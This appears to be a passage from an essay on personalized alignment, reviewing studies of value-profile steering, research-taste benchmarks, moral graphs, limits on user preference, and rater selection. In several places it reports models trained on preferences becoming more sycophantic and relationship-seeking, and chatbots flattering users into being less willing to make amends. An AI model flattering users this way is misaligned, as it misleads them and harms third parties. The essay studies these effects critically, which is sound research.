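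Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to produce advice that fits a person's values. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, who had rated how similar they were to various described people. They also had a language model write 1,501 situations in which two values conflict. For each situation, the program multiplies two numbers:

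$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

Here *u* is how far the user rates value *v* above or below their average, and *r* is how relevant the value is to the situation (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a user rates achievement 1.2 above their average, caring 0.5 above and tradition 0.8 below. If a question about a job offer fully involves achievement and tradition and partly involves caring, the products of *u* and *r* are 1.2 for achievement, 0.25 for caring and −0.8 for tradition. The program picks the two highest, achievement and caring, and steers the advice towards them.

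A language model then scored how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated those scores with the user's profile. The correlation was 0.13 for ordinary advice. Giving the model that wrote the advice the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity made no real difference. Giving it the whole profile raised the correlation to 0.29, and naming only the selected values raised it to 0.37. Combining those instructions with extra training for each value gave the best result, 0.52.

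Human readers noticed a smaller change. Fifty-one people gave the selected values an average rating of 4.62 out of 6 in advice written with those values in the instructions, compared with 4.44 in ordinary advice. They did not rate advice from the method with the best automatic score.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to measure answers by the user's preference, because people may like an answer for reasons unrelated to their values. This should make flattery less of a problem, but the value profile used for scoring still comes from the user. Suppose the user who quarrelled with their sister prizes status above everything. Advice to protect their standing and refuse to apologize could match that profile very well. The score can't show whether they wronged their sister or care too much about status.

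The methods worked least well for people who put power and achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' usual training towards considerate, cautious answers interferes. By their standard, this is a shortfall because those users get advice that fits their values less closely, but someone who thinks people can value power too much might welcome it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice in line with a person's values is probably more persuasive to that person, which would make bad advice harder to resist.

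### Technique by technique

These results suggest that a technique's success depends less on whether the subject is moral than on whether people's own judgments determine the correct answer. Epstein's participants were reporting their own perceptions, so learning to match their reports was the right goal. Each technique in the table therefore needs separate verdicts for predicting a person's moral choices and for finding an answer that the person could get wrong.

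| Technique | Assumption it needs | Does it hold for values? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting scores to choices | A few weighted features explain the choices, and departures from the target are random | Often well enough for prediction. For the target, it fails when raters share a bias or when style stands in for values. | Wojtowicz and colleagues gained 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, models followed the value only 30% of the time. |
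| Pooling across users | Other people's choices are evidence about the right answer for this person | Yes for prediction, since people share many preferences. For the target, only if their errors differ enough to cancel out. | Pooled training brought most of the gain in PRISM-X, but both trained models were also more sycophantic. |
| Per-user weights | A person's differences from other people belong in the target | Yes for what someone perceives or says they value. When the question is what is right, a difference may be a mistake. | Individual training added 1.46 points out of 100 in PRISM-X, and raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.33 for Epstein and colleagues. Neither study tested whether the differences were mistakes. |
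| Query selection | The person's preferences hold still during questioning, and the program fits the right kind of rule | Partly for prediction, because some people change how they decide. Better questions don't remove a bias in the answers. | Epstein and colleagues got useful information from 25 questions. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, the advantage could vanish when preferences or rules didn't fit the assumption. |
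| Held-out testing | The person's own choices are the standard | Yes for prediction, if the new cases separate style from values. No for the target, because the test repeats the rater's mistakes. | A model that had learned only style could pass an ordinary held-out test on Ashkinaze and colleagues' examples. |
| Optimizing a model against the score | A higher score means a better answer, even for answers unlike those the raters saw | It can produce answers people prefer. It is unsafe for the target without a separate check, because training also strengthens whatever else raters reward. | Sycophancy rose by 0.50 and relationship-seeking by 0.63 in PRISM-X. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to make amends. |

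## Ways of learning from raters who may be mistaken

A held-out test can't catch a mistake that the rater keeps making, so the developer needs a standard from outside the rater's choices. Each way of getting one moves some authority from the rater to someone else. If the rater was making a prediction, the developer can check it against later events. Otherwise, the developer can ask raters for their reasons, set limits that no user's preference can change, or choose and prepare the raters more carefully.

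### Waiting to see who was right

Scientists say that a colleague who is good at picking problems and experiments that turn out well has good "taste". Such judgments can be wrong, though the word suggests otherwise, because experiments can fail. Research taste therefore falls somewhere between choosing a paragraph and choosing a patient, and it is one of the few kinds of taste that researchers can score.

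*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models on eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model decides which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. A separate coding program, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. Work on a problem stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn defines taste as efficiency, so a researcher who matches an expert's result with half the computing has twice the expert's taste.

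Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Nobody's opinion of an experiment affects this score. A model gets full credit for a good result even if every expert would have advised against the experiment, which is impossible when the experts' choices are the standard. People still had to choose the problems and decide what would count as a good result on each. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the test leaves out this part, which is the hardest to score by experiment.

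### Teaching a program with hindsight

Most research takes too long for a developer to wait for the outcome of every proposal a user is considering. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, worked backwards instead. They took existing research, mostly in quantum computing and related fields, and reconstructed what each proposal would have looked like before anyone knew the results. They then trained a program in four steps:

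1. A language model, the student, reads a proposal and the literature of its time. It scores the proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, or says which of two proposals is better.
2. A program compares these answers with reference answers that take later evidence into account, and collects the student's errors.
3. A teacher model sees the later evidence, which can include results, citations and follow-up work. It works out why the student went wrong and rewrites the student's instructions. If the student gave a high score for novelty because it believed an unsupported claim, for example, the teacher can demand more evidence for such claims.
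4. The system throws out any revision that gives away an outcome, and keeps the others only if they help on proposals the student hasn't seen.

The procedure targets errors of foresight. It changes only the student's written instructions, so a person can read what hindsight has taught it.

To predict what one researcher will prefer, Fan and colleagues use a weighted sum like the one in reward factorization and add conditional rules:

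$$U_u = w_u^{\top}x + \sum_r \alpha_r\,\phi_r$$

Here *x* lists the differences between two proposals on the six criteria, and *w*ᵤ holds researcher *u*'s weights. Each φ is the difference that one rule makes, and α is how much that rule counts. A rule might apply only when a proposal meets some condition, so the formula can represent judgments that no fixed set of weights can. The weights start at values fitted to the reference answers and are then adjusted using the researcher's own choices.

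Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons between proposals for training and 10 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if the program gave the right answer with the proposals in both orders, and choices the researcher felt sure about counted for more. The full method scored 69.3%, and the best competing method scored 64.2%. A language model given the 15 choices in its prompt scored 47.9%.

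But the program scored 68.0% before it had learned anything about the individual. There were only 70 test pairs, so learning about the individual added the equivalent of about one correct prediction. Leaving out the hindsight training lowered the score only to 67.0%. That isn't surprising, because knowing how research turned out may not help much in predicting what someone would have picked beforehand.

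Hindsight had a clearer effect on the general judgments. A smaller model agreed with the reference answers on 53% of pairs when the teacher revised the student's instructions without seeing later evidence, and on 67% when the teacher saw that evidence. The scores on this test are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test may have had only 30 pairs, in which case the gain is four pairs.

The reference answers came from a panel of language models that had read the later evidence, so later events influenced the student only through the panel's opinions of them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that these answers are not independent human labels. If the panel overrates work that attracts many citations, the student will learn to overrate it too.

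Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals. They may have been predicting which project would succeed, in which case later events could show that one of them was wrong. Or one may have cared more about original ideas and the other about wide application, a disagreement that later events couldn't resolve. The comparison doesn't record their predictions or what they cared about.

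In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also used a future outcome as the standard, but that outcome still consisted of people's choices. They gave language models the literature up to 2025 and scored the models' proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Because the test depends on what researchers chose to pursue, it would penalize a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued and reward a poor one that was fashionable.

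### When experts' opinions have to serve as the truth

Research on preventing harm from future AI systems has to start before those systems exist. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for such research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues turned the scores into 92 pairs of proposals, each with a clear favourite. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

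The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the favourite 60% of the time, and the other models' results could be due to chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% agreement is a rough estimate. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues used one person's score for one proposal and another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

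The best model did better than experts on the test scored by experiments, but worse than experts on the test scored by experts' opinions. The two tests used different models and tasks, so this doesn't show that models are good at designing experiments and bad at judging proposals. In TASTE, the correct answer for each pair is the opinion of one researcher who felt sure of it. If that researcher was wrong and the model was right, the test marks the model wrong. Baig and colleagues say they use human judgment because nothing better exists for the tasks that are hardest to check.

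Some of the models' errors can be detected without knowing which proposal is better. For example, Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 picked the favourite in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it picked the favourite in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would get about half of those right, so Fable 5 seems to have applied a consistent standard that differed from the researchers'.

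Giving the models examples of the researchers' choices helped only some models. In their explanations, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. They were learning the rater's personal preferences, although the purpose was to learn to tell good proposals from bad ones.

### Asking what the rater was weighing

Most moral questions have no later event that settles them. If a rater gives a kidney to the younger of two patients, the hospital can find out how long that patient lives, but not whether age should have counted. A developer can still ask raters to explain their choices. Asking is meant to catch choices made for reasons that shouldn't carry over to other cases, or that the rater wouldn't defend.

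*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting values directly and storing them in a *moral graph*. Each entry consists of a context, a card describing one value, and a card describing another value that people consider wiser in that context. For the user who has quarrelled with their sister, the context might be a person asking for advice about a family conflict. One card might describe standing by the person, and the other helping them see what the conflict was like for their relative. If participants judge the second wiser, the graph records a link from the first card to the second.

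This is still a pairwise comparison, but of values instead of answers. Participants don't see a finished reply, so a warm tone or extra length can't influence their choice. This avoids the mixing of style and values that led the models in Ashkinaze's test to make mistakes. Participants who are asked which value is wiser also know that the question is about more than their own enjoyment.

Participants can still share a bias. If most of them think that loyalty to the person asking is always wiser, adding more participants will only strengthen that link, and the split into *v* and *b* applies to judgments of wisdom just as it does to choices between answers. The graph also doesn't contain the replies themselves, so a model has to turn "help the person see the other side" into an actual reply, and it may do so badly. Authority moves from the rater who chooses an answer to the participants who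 judge values, and partly to whoever decides what may go on a card.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed the idea further with many co-authors in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which proposes that AI systems work with "thick models of value". These models restrict what can count as a value, roughly as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. They should separate love, responsibility and community from tastes, fads and addictions. Preferences alone can't do this, because a person who puts their career before their relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

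Edelman and colleagues also point out that a program that chooses its own questions must already have some idea of the value it is asking about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, it has to pick cases such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. The active-learning methods in the kidney studies avoided this problem because researchers had already listed the features that could matter.

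They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It will also be hard to tell a value from a fad without taking sides. Someone who gives up a career to join a strict religious community may be acting on their deepest value or under pressure from new friends, and observers will tend to classify the choice by what they think of the religion.

### Letting preference decide within limits

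A developer can also leave the user's score alone and restrict where it applies, as both Gârbacea and Kazeev and Phan propose. Within limits that are the same for everyone, the user's preference decides:

$$y^* = \underset{y \in A(x)}{\arg\max}\; r_u(x,y)$$

*A*(*x*) is the set of acceptable answers to prompt *x*, and *r*ᵤ is the user's personal score. Suppose the user with the sister would give 2.0 to an answer that excuses their behavior, 1.2 to a warm answer that says they should apologize, and 0.4 to a blunt one that says the same. If the first answer is unacceptable because the user was clearly in the wrong, they get the warm answer, so their scores determine only the tone.

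The result can be different if the developer subtracts a penalty instead of setting a limit. With a penalty of 0.5, the excuse still scores 1.5 and wins. If a user likes flattery enough, that preference will outweigh any penalty, but it can't override a limit.

Comparisons can't set a limit, because the scores they produce have no zero point. The scores can rank the three answers but not show where acceptable ones begin. Someone has to judge answers one at a time, or write a rule for deciding which are acceptable. If a model applies the rule, and developers trained it on judgments from raters who like flattery, the bias has only moved from the score to the limit.

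The limits also have to fit cases that nobody thought of. Developers often write them in plain language, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. Edelman and colleagues criticize both for leaving too much to a model's interpretation. Their example is a moderation system that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. They expect developers to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. Written rules still have an advantage over a reward model, because people outside the company can read them and object.

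Neither Gârbacea nor Kazeev and Phan test the limits they argue for, but Cheng's experiments offer some indirect support. How right participants felt depended on the chatbot's verdict and hardly at all on its tone, so letting users choose the tone should do little harm. But participants were less willing to go back to a chatbot that criticized them, so a company that limits flattery may lose users to one that doesn't. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make little use of the authority that limits give them.

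### Choosing and preparing the raters

A developer can look for raters who resemble Hume's true judges, or give ordinary raters more information and time. Both approaches aim to reduce mistakes caused by ignorance, haste and misreading, and TASTE shows how much they can achieve.

Baig and colleagues assigned four researchers to each set of proposals. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were. To see whether discussion improved the judgments, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Comparing across pairs was sensible, because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

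| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Researchers initially agreed only slightly more often than chance, and discussion didn't help overall. Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers still felt strongly confident about afterwards, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could be due to chance because each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons. Most of the improvement that Baig and colleagues report, from 53% to 68%, therefore depends on discarding the judgments people were unsure of, which were more than four-fifths of the total. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons.

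Discarding unsure judgments amounts to giving raters the option not to decide. This works well for a test, which needs only some questions with trustworthy answers. It is riskier for training, because a model that learns only from confident judgments gets no examples of indecision, and the models in the kidney studies already showed far less indecision than people did. Raters can also be confident and wrong, for example when they share a false belief about vaccination.

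The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
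| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing, more time and better information could resolve the disagreements that come from misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which are about a third of the total. Running experiments would resolve those that come from different expectations. In the remaining fifth of cases, researchers understood the same proposal but weighed its merits differently, and more expertise might not lead them to agree. If the developer chose raters who already agreed, the data would no longer show this disagreement, even though nobody had resolved it.

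The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Another objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't, so the test didn't show that models are worse than researchers. The benchmark's defender agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but thought that a capable model should be able to use extra time to reason alone. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

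Selecting raters for their knowledge gives authority to experts and to whoever picks them. For moral questions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give some of that authority to the people affected by the answer.

### The charge of paternalism

All these methods allow someone to overrule an adult who has said what they want. This is most objectionable when the user alone will live with the result. Suppose a user wants to leave a secure job to write novels and prefers the answer that encourages them. A panel with hindsight may know that most novelists earn little. Designers of value cards may suspect that the user is following a fad, a company may have a rule about financial risk, and careful raters may all advise against leaving. The user can reply that it is their life and ask Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", which has no good answer here.

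The charge of paternalism is partly answered if the correction only adds information. A chatbot can tell the user what novelists earn and then help with the resignation letter. The user learns something they might have missed and still makes the decision. It is also not paternalistic to give people an impartial opinion when they ask for one. Many of Cheng's participants believed the flattering chatbot had done so.

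Defenders of correction have a stronger reply when other people bear the consequences, because only the person who holds a claim can give it up. An upset user can waive their own claim to candid advice and ask for comfort, but they can't waive their sister's claim to fair treatment, a patient's claim to be considered for a kidney, or a writer's claim to their own stories, so a developer who protects those people isn't acting as the user's guardian.

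The reply covers less than it first appears to. Almost every decision affects somebody, so it could justify correcting nearly anything unless someone specifies which effects count. It also doesn't establish who should speak for people outside the conversation. Advice also isn't an act, since the user still decides whether to apologize, and a friend may take the user's side in private without wronging the sister. But unlike a friend, a chatbot may also be advising the sister about the same quarrel. If it takes each user's side, it will tell both of them that the other should apologize.

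For a style that nobody else has to live with, the objection to paternalism wins outright, and a correction that makes sense for ethics becomes a mistake. Suppose a user likes ornate prose in their diary:

- Later events can't prove them wrong, unless the event is their own change of heart. Readers' preference for plain prose ten years from now would be irrelevant.
- Asking for reasons may do damage. Wilson's students chose posters they liked less a few weeks later when they first had to explain themselves, and a system that filters out tastes to find values would discard exactly what the user wants it to learn.
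- A limit on flattery would spoil the comic birthday poem that calls the user a genius.
- Trained raters could make the diary better written by their own standards, and the user would enjoy it less.

The same user may ask an hour later whether the diary is good enough to publish. They still like ornate prose, but they are now asking how other people will respond to the diary, so an editor's opinion, sales of similar books and a frank answer have become relevant.
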